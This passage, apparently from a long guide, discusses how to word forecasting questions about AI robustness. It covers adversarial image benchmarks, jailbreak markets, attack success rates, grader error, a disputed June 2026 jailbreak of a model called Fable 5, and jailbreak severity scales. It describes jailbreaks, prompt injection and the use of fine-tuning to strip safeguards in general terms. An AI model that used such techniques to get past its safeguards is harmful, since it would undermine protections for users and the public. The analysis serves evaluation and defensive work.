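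The unadjusted median date passed in September 2026, and it is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved the question since. Seventy-eight forecasters in six years is few for such a famous problem, and they have little reason to return to the question because there is no visible event to watch.

### A clean answer to a narrower question

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three measured capabilities in competition mathematics, exam knowledge and video recognition. The fourth measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, after an attacker had made small bounded changes to the photographs.

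Researchers call this figure robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* describes the usual version, a leaderboard named RobustBench. The attacker may shift each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a standard suite of programs called AutoAttack searches for the worst shift. The score is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly. Because the attacks are software that the people who submit a classifier can run, the test always produces a number and the question will always have an answer. Nobody has to show that no attack works or wait for someone to try one.

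The forecasters expected 70.4% for June 2022, but the best classifier reached 66.6%. Their forecasts for the other three benchmarks were too low. They expected 12.7% in mathematics (the result was 50.3%), 57.1% on the exams (67.5%) and 73.0% on video (75.3%). Steinhardt found this contrast somewhat worrying because capabilities seemed to be moving quickly and safety slowly.

That may be right, but the CIFAR-10 question alone is weak evidence for it. The forecasters missed by 3.8 percentage points, and they had given the range containing the true figure a non-negligible probability. Their forecasts for mathematics and exams were much worse, with the results outside the 90% intervals. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt called these two the most notable of the four benchmarks. CodeSOTA lists two models from 2023 at 70.7% and 71.1% on CIFAR-10, so the field reached the robustness level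 forecast for mid-2022 perhaps a year late.

As a piece of question writing this is the most successful of the cases. It had a number, a date and a public method, and it resolved without a quarrel. The trouble is how little of adversarial robustness it covers. Brown and colleagues had bounded the share of all possible images that a test of this kind reaches, using larger pictures. For CIFAR-10 the sum goes as follows. Each image consists of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values, each value can take 256 levels, and the attacker can reach at most 17 of them (eight up, eight down and no change). Even with the neighbourhoods of all 10,000 test images added together, the share is at most

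$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 17^{3072}}{256^{3072}} \approx 10^{-3614}$$

This figure exaggerates the gap, because nearly all the remaining images are coloured static that no attacker would send. But they also include every rotated, cropped or new photograph. Brown and colleagues point out that a defence against small changes to all the pixels doesn't protect against small rotations. A classifier that no image can fool must do well on CIFAR-10's bounded changes, but a classifier can do well on those and still fail on tilted photographs. The question therefore does very well on one of Dafoe's two probabilities and poorly on the other.

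The two designs also required very different levels of robustness. A robust accuracy of 66.6% was the best result in the world, even though it meant that a third of the test images were misclassified. A single such error would have eliminated a defence from the bird-or-bicycle contest.

A question of this type should also specify which attacks the score is based on. RobustBench, in documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, invites researchers to submit attacks stronger than its standard suite. Such an attack can lower an old classifier's score even though the classifier hasn't changed. Deadlines can cause trouble for capability scores too (the record mathematics result came out on the day Steinhardt's forecasts fell due), but an exam result doesn't usually get worse afterwards. The writer can avoid a dispute by fixing the suite of attacks as it stands on the resolution date and ignoring later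 corrections.

### "Reliably withstand"

Nicholas Carlini helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest, and six years later he wrote a much shorter robustness question. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers for about 30 forecasts. He complained that people with strong opinions on AI avoid claims that events could refute, saying that AI "can never reason" rather than that it will never beat a person at Go.

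One of his questions became a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and where the creator of a market normally settles it. The market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, also covers prompt injection. An open-weight system is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and SOTA stands for "state of the art". In September 2025 the market gave these chances that such a system would exist:

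| By 1 January | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 22% | 51% | 57% | 76% | 83% |

The chance rises by 29 percentage points in the first interval, then by 6, 19 and 7. No theory of AI security predicts that pattern. The market showed Ṁ116 of play money, and Manifold offers newcomers Ṁ1,000, so one person could easily have produced any of these figures. They are therefore very weak evidence of what informed people believed.

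The criteria set three conditions for reliably withstanding attack: no research paper shows how to break the system, there is general agreement that breaking it is hard, and the model has been "out for a while". They don't require perfection, and they give Linux, Chrome, Word and PDF viewers as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks today. These phrases work poorly as resolution criteria, partly because they conflict with each other.

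Counting research papers gives the resolver something to look up. But it leaves out breaks that appear in a blog post, a government report or a bug tracker, and it counts a paper that breaks the model once in ten thousand attempts. Like any count of published breaks, it also makes little-studied models look more robust. The paper's date can matter too. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reported a general weakness of open-weight models on 18 February 2026. If it had been the first paper of its kind, a resolver who settled the January 2026 answer promptly would have found no break in the literature, while one who waited until March would have found a break affecting models that were already on the market in January.

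A question that resolves on general agreement needs to specify whose agreement counts. *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, a market with a deadline at the end of 2024, handled this better by naming nine people whose endorsement would count, including the market's own author. Others could be added, and everyone on the list had to be known for balanced judgement. Naming experts makes it possible to resolve the question, but they still have to say something quotable, and an expert who thinks the matter is settled may not bother. Carlini's wording names no one, so the best available substitute is probably the tone of the specialist literature. *Open technical problems in open weight AI model risk management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and finds little research on safety tools for such models, so nobody who read it could conclude that specialists agree the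 problem is solved.

The requirement that a model be "out for a while" is useful because a model released yesterday has survived only a day of attacks. But the criteria don't specify how long "a while" is, which makes each deadline in the market uncertain by that length of time. If it means six months, only a model released by July 2025 could have counted for January 2026. In that case, the traders who priced that answer at 22% in September were betting on a model they could already download and test, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about how the resolver would decide. The phrase also conflicts with "state of the art", because developers release new models so often that a year-old model is rarely still among the best. The criteria don't specify whether a model has to be state of the art when it is released or when the question resolves, or whether it has to lead all models or only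 open-weight ones.

The comparison with ordinary software is the most helpful phrase, but it also conflicts most with the others. It implies that "reliably" means something like the security of a web browser. But researchers regularly publish working attacks on browsers, so Chrome would fail the requirement that no papers show how to break it. Chrome counts as secure because Google repairs each hole quickly and sends the repair to everybody. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model, since the old copies stay on other people's computers, where anyone can keep attacking them. A model with many published breaks and quick replacements would therefore pass under the software comparison but fail under the clause on papers.

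Even the word "jailbreak" is open to dispute. The market's criteria define it as someone trying to get a model to do something "it wasn't supposed to do", but don't specify who decides what that is. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris on the supposed jailbreak that led the US government to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026. She said researchers had asked the model to review code for security issues. That is ordinary work for a programmer. The market's title also mentions prompt injection, but the criteria never define it, so the resolver would have to guess how to treat a model that resisted jailbreaks but obeyed instructions planted in web pages.

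Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, said his forecasts were about 2027 and 2030, so the January 2026 deadline seems to be the market's own addition. In his scheme, January 2026 was the month of the first reminder email. It is unclear how Manifold resolved that answer, as the latest copy of the market dates from September 2025. It should have resolved No, because a month before the deadline the UK AI Security Institute had reported universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and nobody was claiming general agreement that open-weight models were hard to break. The loose wording did no harm while the answer was this obvious, but it would matter if a strong open-weight model had resisted every attack for eight months except one reported in a disputed paper.

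Carlini and his colleagues wrote pages of rules about labelling birds for their prize contest, but he wrote only a few sentences for a question in his questionnaire. That question could reasonably be brief, since no money was at stake and he needed answers from readers who would spend a minute on each question. A forecasting site that borrows such a question has to supply the missing detailed rules.

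### Who has to have tried, and whose attacks count

Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, published on 30 December 2025, gives their probabilities for several dozen events. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that builds many benchmarks. Two of their questions contain clauses about attackers that are worth copying after some corrections.

One question is whether, by the end of 2026, an AI will be able to tell from video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they touch. The system counts as highly reliable only if red teamers (people whose job is to look for failures) or the public have had "ample opportunity" to search for videos of real games that it gets wrong. It should also miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Ren and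 Khoja put the chance at 40%.

The opportunity clause stops a defence from counting as strong merely because nobody had the chance to attack it. A company can't announce a chess referee on 30 December and have the question resolve Yes the next day. But the clause requires only that red teamers had ample opportunity to look for failures. If the company opens its system to everybody for three months and nobody tries to break it, the clause is met even though the system is untested. A better clause would require a minimum amount of testing, such as 200 hours by people with a stated qualification.

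The criteria combine a search for the worst case with a 1% limit on the average case, and they don't say which videos the limit applies to. If 10,000 videos of tournament games contain 50 blatant violations and the system misses one, it has missed 2% of them and fails. If 20,000 videos contain 101 violations and it again misses one, it passes. Red teamers search for failures and keep only what they find, so the system will be wrong in every video they collect. Those videos prove that failures exist, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

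The word "real" also limits the attacker. It presumably excludes doctored video, but it is unclear whether it excludes a game played in order to attack the system. For example, two friends could play a game in which one of them brushes a bishop with his sleeve, using a gesture he had practised until it fooled the system.

The other question is whether hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, will be roughly a fixed problem by the end of 2028. Ren and Khoja put this at 85%. Under their criteria, it can still resolve Yes if most everyday users can't produce a hallucination but "adversarially crafted strings created by experts" can. The exclusion is sensible because the question is about ordinary reliability, and a single clever prompt would otherwise resolve it as No. But a reader who sees "85% chance that hallucinations are fixed" could easily mistake it for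 a forecast about robustness, even though the criteria exclude attacks by experts.

The boundary between experts and everyday users will shift once an attack is published. An expert may need a month to find a string that makes a model invent court cases, but after the expert posts it on a forum, an everyday user can paste it in ten seconds. Under the clause, the break still doesn't count because an expert created the string, even if a million people are using it. Yet the clause's opening condition, that most everyday users can't produce a hallucination, would by then be false. A time limit would help, for example by excluding expert attacks only if everyday users have not taken them up within 60 days.

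Neither question has a named judge. Evaluators "or broad public consensus" decide the touch-move chess question. For the hallucination question, the fact must be "widely acknowledged", although it would also be enough for a developer to show, even on its own internal benchmarks, that its model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. Naming a judge is better, and Ren and Khoja do so for two questions about mathematics, which Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto will judge. Neither deadline has passed, and the chess deadline comes first, at the end of December 2026.

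### What each question fixed and left open

| Question | Resolver | Forecast | Outcome | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest, Brown and colleagues | Human labellers, then a review board | None | Warm-up claimed solved; no sign that the main contest opened | Break, abstaining, access, labelling, 90 days | Size of the prize; who ends the warm-up; what happens if the contest never starts |
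| Question 2644, Metaculus | Metaculus' administrators | Median 21 September 2026; 16.8% after 2030 | No known resolution | Closing date; attackers are "unrestricted" | What "made robust" means in the headline, and on which day it happens |
| CIFAR-10 under bounded changes, Steinhardt | Published benchmark scores | 70.4% for June 2022 | 66.6% | Images, kind of attack, date, unit of measurement | Every attack outside the bounds; later and stronger attacks |
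| Open-weight model that withstands jailbreaks, Carlini and Manifold | Creator of the market | 22% by January 2026; 83% by January 2030 | January 2026 answer unclear | Openness of the model; yearly deadlines | Whose agreement counts, how long "a while" is, what the model should refuse |
| Touch-move referee, Ren and Khoja | Evaluators or public consensus | 40% by the end of 2026 | Still open | Attackers must have had a chance; error rates | How much searching is "ample"; which videos the 1% refers to |
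| Hallucinations, Ren and Khoja | Wide acknowledgement, or a developer's demonstration | 85% by the end of 2028 | Still open | Expert-crafted strings need not prevent a Yes | What happens when ordinary users copy an expert's string |

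## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

How hard it is to define a successful attack depends on what the system produces. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, once the human labellers had agreed on what a picture showed, anyone could check whether an image classifier had labelled it correctly. A chatbot produces text, and there is usually no single right answer to compare it with.

### From wrong labels to harmful answers

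*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness became harder to define, achieve and measure when researchers moved from classifiers to language models. Researchers could measure attacks on classifiers by counting wrong labels on a test set, but attacks on language models aim for "harmful" output, which nobody can define with a formula. People also struggle to recognise harmful output. Someone without training can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work, whereas labellers can recognise a bird without knowing any ornithology.

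Harmful text in the answer isn't enough to show that an attack succeeded, either. Rando and colleagues mention a trivial attack in which the user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The reply contains harmful content, but the user has gained nothing. Criteria that accept any "harmful output" would count this as a successful attack.

They also report the opposing view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid a certain behaviour, whatever the context, while a classifier has to pick the right label every time. This is plausible when anyone can recognise the behaviour on sight, such as revealing a particular password. It is much less plausible for "helping a burglar", because the same explanation of how a lock works can help both a burglar and a locksmith's apprentice.

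Systems that take actions leave better evidence. If an assistant reads a web page with a planted instruction and forwards a private email to a stranger, the mail server's log shows that the message was sent. But the log doesn't show whether the user had authorised it. An assistant whose owner told it to send the agenda to anyone who asks is following instructions when it does so. In *Explained*, Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique. A question writer can follow this advice by naming a forbidden action in advance, such as a payment to a certain test account, and checking the log for it. The drawback is that if an agent leaks its owner's home address but makes no payment, the attack counts as unsuccessful.

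### Three rules, three success rates

For text, the rule for counting successes can greatly change the result. Suppose testers use one jailbreak to send Model A 200 requests for help with burglary. It refuses 90. Another 50 replies are harmless, such as a history of locks or advice on protecting a house. The remaining 60 contain instructions for burglars. A locksmith finds that 42 of these are useless, because they describe parts that the locks don't have or repeat what is on the packaging. The other 18 are correct and would help a burglar.

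The testers then send the same requests to Model B, which refuses far more often but knows more about locks. The attack success rate, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, depends on the rule for success:

| What counts as success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply that isn't a refusal | 110 of 200, or 55% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| A harmful reply | 60 of 200, or 30% | 36 of 200, or 18% |
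| A harmful reply that is correct and useful | 18 of 200, or 9% | 30 of 200, or 15% |

Model A looks nearly three times as easy to attack under the first rule, but Model B is the more helpful to burglars. No conversion factor can turn one rule's rate into another's, because 16% of Model A's non-refusals were useful and 75% of Model B's were. A question about whether Model A's rate will exceed 25% would resolve Yes under the first two rules and No under the third. (Under none of them would the jailbreak reach FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.)

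Even the third rule can overstate the danger, because a burglar who receives Model A's 60 sets of instructions doesn't know which 18 work. With Model B, 30 out of 36 work, so whichever set he tries will probably work.

The first rule is popular because a computer can apply it. According to Rando and colleagues, many automatic judges treat any non-refusal as a success by default. *JADES* (2025), a paper on judging jailbreaks, criticises older methods that look for words such as "sure" or run a detector for toxic language. A word search can count a harmless history of locks as a success because it begins with "Sure!", and a toxicity detector can miss accurate instructions for opening a safe because they contain no toxic language. *JADES* treats judgement by human experts as the most accurate method, but too expensive for large tests.

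A writer can combine the rules to reduce the grading work. Every correct and useful reply is also a harmful one, and every harmful reply is a non-refusal, so a program can discard the refusals and leave the locksmith 110 replies to read instead of 200. The program has to check each reply to the end, because a simple keyword search would discard a successful attack in which the reply opens with "I can't help with that" and then helps.

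Real tests have reported more than one rate for the same prompts. For its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025, Scale AI ran 1,000 hostile prompts against each model and ranked the models by "high harm" replies only. A separate blog post gave the figures with "low harm" replies included. Scale AI acknowledged that the definition of harm depends on a product's purpose, so it is likely to differ between companies.

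Scale AI's later benchmark, *Fortress*, has more than 1,010 prompts written by experts. A panel of language models marks the responses using a separate scheme for each prompt, and forecasters can argue about a scheme before anyone's score depends on it. Fortress also pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless prompts, so a chatbot that refuses everything gets a visibly bad mark.

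### Comparing rates from different tests

Two tests with the same rule can still produce very different rates for the same model. One reason is the number of tries. If a jailbreak works with probability $p$ on each independent try, and the testers count a request as answered when any of $k$ tries succeeds, the rate they report is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A jailbreak that works 3% of the time has a 3% chance of succeeding in one try and a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing them without knowing the number of tries could mistake the difference for a large decline in safety.

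The judge is another reason. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of the real breaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other replies. If the true success rate is $p$, the testers will on average report

$$r = sp + f(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rate of 1% becomes a reported rate of about 5.9%, and a model that never fails still has a reported rate of 5%.

False alarms from an automatic judge matter most when a single break settles the question. If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless replies is above 99.99%. That false alarm would resolve the question as "broken" even if no attack had succeeded. An automatic judge can select the suspicious replies, but a person has to confirm a break before it counts.

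MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, reports the difference between a model's safety score under normal conditions and its score under attack, using the same marking scheme for both. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the false alarms cancel out, leaving

$$(s-f)(p_{\text{attack}}-p_{\text{normal}})$$

With the judge above, the reported difference is 85% of the true one, which is a much smaller distortion. But the difference is a poor measure of how safe a model is. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 40% of plain requests and 45% of disguised ones has a difference of only five points.

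Attacks can also change the judge's error rates. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that testers record a successful attack as a failure. A defence can also benefit from harmful replies that the judge misses. If a developer filters its model's replies with the same program that the testers use as a judge, the filter will remove every reply the judge would flag, and the model will get a perfect score.

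One search can find a jailbreak that another misses. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak elicited help with cyberattacks from the same model. Both results can be true because FAR.AI's covers only the attacks in its toolkit. A question that compares models or years should therefore take all its figures from one named test, with the same rule for what counts as success, the same number of tries and the same judge. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides such figures for four models, which FAR.AI tested under identical conditions.

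The writer also has to decide how often an attack must work before it counts as a break. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a harmful reply may never appear again. One solution is to send the attack five more times and require at least three successes. An attack that works 80% of the time has a 94% chance of passing this check, while one that works 10% of the time has a less than 1% chance. The less reliable attack is still dangerous if the attacker can retry for free and needs only one good answer. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's only copy of its accounts, a single confirmed success should be enough.

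### The Fable 5 dispute

The dispute that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was about what counts as a serious jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic had released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and as Fable 5, for the public, with safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found that a rephrased request got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an intruder could exploit the flaw.

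The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. When it ran the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration code. On the day of the order, Anthropic also complained that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

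*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, apparently yielding information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". On 26 June, CNAS still regarded the jailbreak's severity as contested.

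The government also had an argument that didn't depend on what the Amazon transcripts contained. By Anthropic's account, the model behind the safeguards was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after its release, somebody had got past the safeguards by rephrasing a request. Weaker models could produce the same answers, which showed that those answers were harmless, but officials couldn't yet know whether the same technique would get the model to do more dangerous work. Anthropic later reported that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

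Anthropic's own policy also partly supports the government's position. In a list of cyber uses published in July, Anthropic included developing exploits, or working methods of using a flaw, among the activities it expected Fable 5 to block. It considered finding flaws that other tools can already find a low-risk activity. The safeguards should therefore arguably have stopped the demonstration code, even if any model could have written it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code.

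The two sides were using different definitions, and Anthropic used both. *Redeploying Fable 5* defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and Amazon had found one under that definition. But when a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed in June to have jailbroken the same model, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must both get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Amazon's result probably doesn't count under this narrower definition.

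The broad definition, which counts every bypass, would make more cautious developers look less secure. Suppose two developers have the same model, but one blocks only requests for malware and the other also blocks advice on setting up a firewall. A prompt that obtains firewall advice would be a jailbreak of the second developer's model but ordinary use of the first's. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes a bypass that reaches only into the margin as minor, and puts all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in that category.

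The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government could still say it had got a vulnerability fixed, and Anthropic could say the vulnerability had never mattered, because nobody had ruled on the definition.

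A forecasting site could not have left the matter there. If it had asked in early June whether anyone would jailbreak Fable 5 before July, the answer would have depended on the rule:

| Rule for a break | Answer |
|---|---|
| Someone gets a reply that the safeguards should have blocked | Yes |
| Someone gets help that other available models don't give | No, according to Anthropic's tests |
| One technique unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour | No, according to Anthropic |

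Even without the Amazon report, the first rule would have made a poor question, because forecasters would have been predicting something that had already happened. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

### Two severity scales

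After the dispute, developers tried to agree on a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

In November the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

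Both systems score four factors. The FMF scores each from 0 to 3.

| Factor | CJS draft | FMF score of 0 | FMF score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | From 0 to 4; a 4 means expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences | No better than existing models and tools | As capable in cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
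| Breadth, or scope: how many kinds of task it works for | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Higher if it needs less effort and less skill with language models | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full score if it is public | Needs a large budget, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

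Anthropic adds the four scores and uses a table to convert the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, raters may raise the calculated level if, for example, the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

The FMF groups capability gain and scope as severity, and the other two factors as likelihood. It adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest.

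An invented case shows how the scoring works. In January 2027 a student finds a rephrased request that gets a model to search any program for many kinds of security flaw, but not to write malware. The request works on the first attempt, a novice can use it to automate the whole search, and the student posts it on a public forum. The jailbroken model searches as well as it would without safeguards and finds flaws that no other available tool can. Experts expect severe harm if criminals use it.

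| Factor | CJS draft | FMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth, or scope | Above 0, because it finds many kinds of flaw | Between 0 and 2 |
| Ease of use | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Full score | 3 |

The case would land at or near the top of either scale. But on the FMF's scale, a rater could score its scope as 0 because searching for flaws is one action, or as 1 or 2 because the jailbreak works on any program. If the rater adds the scores, the total would be 9 to 11 out of 12. Press accounts define scope differently, with Tom's Hardware describing it as the number of unrelated tasks and Kumari as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is, so a question writer should work from the framework itself.

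A year later, several free programs can find the same flaws. The student's request still works and the model gives the same answers as before, but the capability gain is now zero on both scales. The CJS level therefore drops straight to 0, and the FMF rating falls to the bottom of its range, even though any novice can still find and use the jailbreak.

### Using a severity score to settle a question

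Anthropic intended the baseline to move in this way, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to the flaw that month would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For a security team deciding what to fix first, this is sensible. For a forecast about safeguards it is a nuisance. If $C$ is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and $B_t$ is what other tools allow at time $t$, the capability gain behaves roughly like

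$$G_t = \max(0,\ C - B_t)$$

A developer can therefore get better scores without improving its safeguards if $B_t$ rises. The answer to "Will any jailbreak of this company's models reach CJS-3 in 2028?" depends partly on other developers' models.

Careless rivals would also help the company. Tom's Hardware includes language models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can make a jailbreak worthless to an attacker. If a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses nothing, the value of all the first company's jailbreaks to attackers drops towards zero, even though the world has become more dangerous.

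The remedy is a dated comparison set, a list of the models and tools available on the day the question opened. The list should name exact versions and state whether it includes models an attacker would have to jailbreak first. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report would have been a good start because they named the models. But a fixed list causes drift in the opposite direction. By 2029 an ordinary assistant's routine work may beat that of every 2026 tool, so even a trivial jailbreak would show a large gain. A fixed list therefore suits questions that run for a year or two. For a longer question, the writer can compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, as the FMF does for its top score. That comparison measures how much the safeguards hold back, but it requires access to the unguarded model, which the developer may not grant.

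The scales will also change, since one is an early draft and the other is open for comments. The writer should fix the version by copying the definition of each score, and the table that converts totals into levels, into the fine print. It is also better to resolve on the calculated score and ignore any discretionary increase. The criteria also need to give a date for the score, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0 for discoverability on the CJS scale, but gets the full score on the day it leaks.

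Both scales cover only cyber misuse. Neither can rate a jailbreak that provides a recipe for a nerve agent, so a question that uses either scale should have "cyberattack" in its headline. The four axes that CNAS proposes are more general: how many requests the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working through long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. A question writer could use these axes for chemistry or biology but would have to supply the points and thresholds.

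The security firm 0DIN has a scale that isn't limited to one kind of misuse. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* computes a score out of 10:

$$10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F)$$

where $V$ is the share of companies affected, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and $F$ the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has 80% quality scores 6.95. A perfect jailbreak of one company's only model among the same ten would score 6.65. As many as four of the ten points depend on how many companies and models are affected, so the scale suits a question about the industry better than one about a single system.

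Whichever scale the writer picks, developers may end up rating their own failures. Anthropic asks researchers to send potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 to its programme, and it performed the comparison that found Amazon's result harmless. It may well have been right, but a developer that chooses the comparison tools and scores the expertise involved can shift a jailbreak's rating by a level or more without saying anything false. The rule against lowering the final score doesn't help if the first score is too low.

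An outside rater removes this conflict. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and assess their severity. CAISI is independent of the developers, but it belongs to the department that ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, so it would have been an awkward judge of whether they were justified. A forecasting site could instead appoint three security experts with no stake in the developer or the question, show them the transcripts in confidence, and use the median of their scores for each factor.

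## Specifying the system and what "unrestricted" allows the attacker

Even with a precise definition of a break, forecasters need to know which system has to withstand the attacks and what the attackers may do to it. Metaculus question 2644, on image recognition, specifies what attackers may do with only the word "unrestricted". Suppose a museum claims that its website's chatbot withstands unrestricted attack. One visitor might think this means people can type whatever they like, another that attackers may also copy the model to their own computers and switch off its filters, and a third that attackers have unlimited time and money. The museum may be right under the first interpretation, but it is almost certainly wrong under the third.

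### Any input, any access, any resources

In research on image classifiers, the word is about inputs. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define it formally. Let $O$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people would give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

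$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

An unrestricted attacker does not have to stay close to an existing photograph, but people must still recognise what the image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) defines the term more narrowly, as making large, visible changes to an existing image without misleading a human viewer. A question writer can therefore allow "any input" to an image classifier, but has to state whether attackers may create new images and who will check what they show.

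Inputs to a language model don't need labels, because any text that fits is allowed and a break is defined by the model's reply. But text can reach a model through several channels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on its leaderboard, lists the system prompt (standing instructions that the model gives more weight than a user's), earlier turns of the conversation, the user's message, tool results and follow-up messages. A visitor to the museum's website controls only the messages they type. A programmer who uses the same model through the developer's programming interface (API) can also write the system prompt and invent earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. "Any input" is specific enough once the writer has named the channels.

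"Any access" could include reading the model's weights, retraining it, disabling its filters or bribing an employee. If the writer doesn't list what is allowed, the resolver has to guess. Brown and colleagues described the attacks in their bird-or-bicycle contest as completely unrestricted, but attackers could win only by submitting a picture, so breaking into the organisers' server and altering the classifier would not have counted.

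The milestone is unattainable if the attacker has unlimited resources. If a harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each independent try, an attacker who makes three million tries has a 95% chance of getting it. Open-weight models are even easier to attack. Their users can fine-tune them (train them further on new examples), and according to *Open technical problems in open weight AI model risk management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. People have already created thousands of modified text models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

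A developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has nothing to reveal once its safeguards are gone. Filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one version of it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. An attacker with unlimited resources could train the missing material back in. A question that allows unlimited resources would therefore have an obvious answer on the day it opened, and forecasts on it would be uninformative.

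### What a certificate proves

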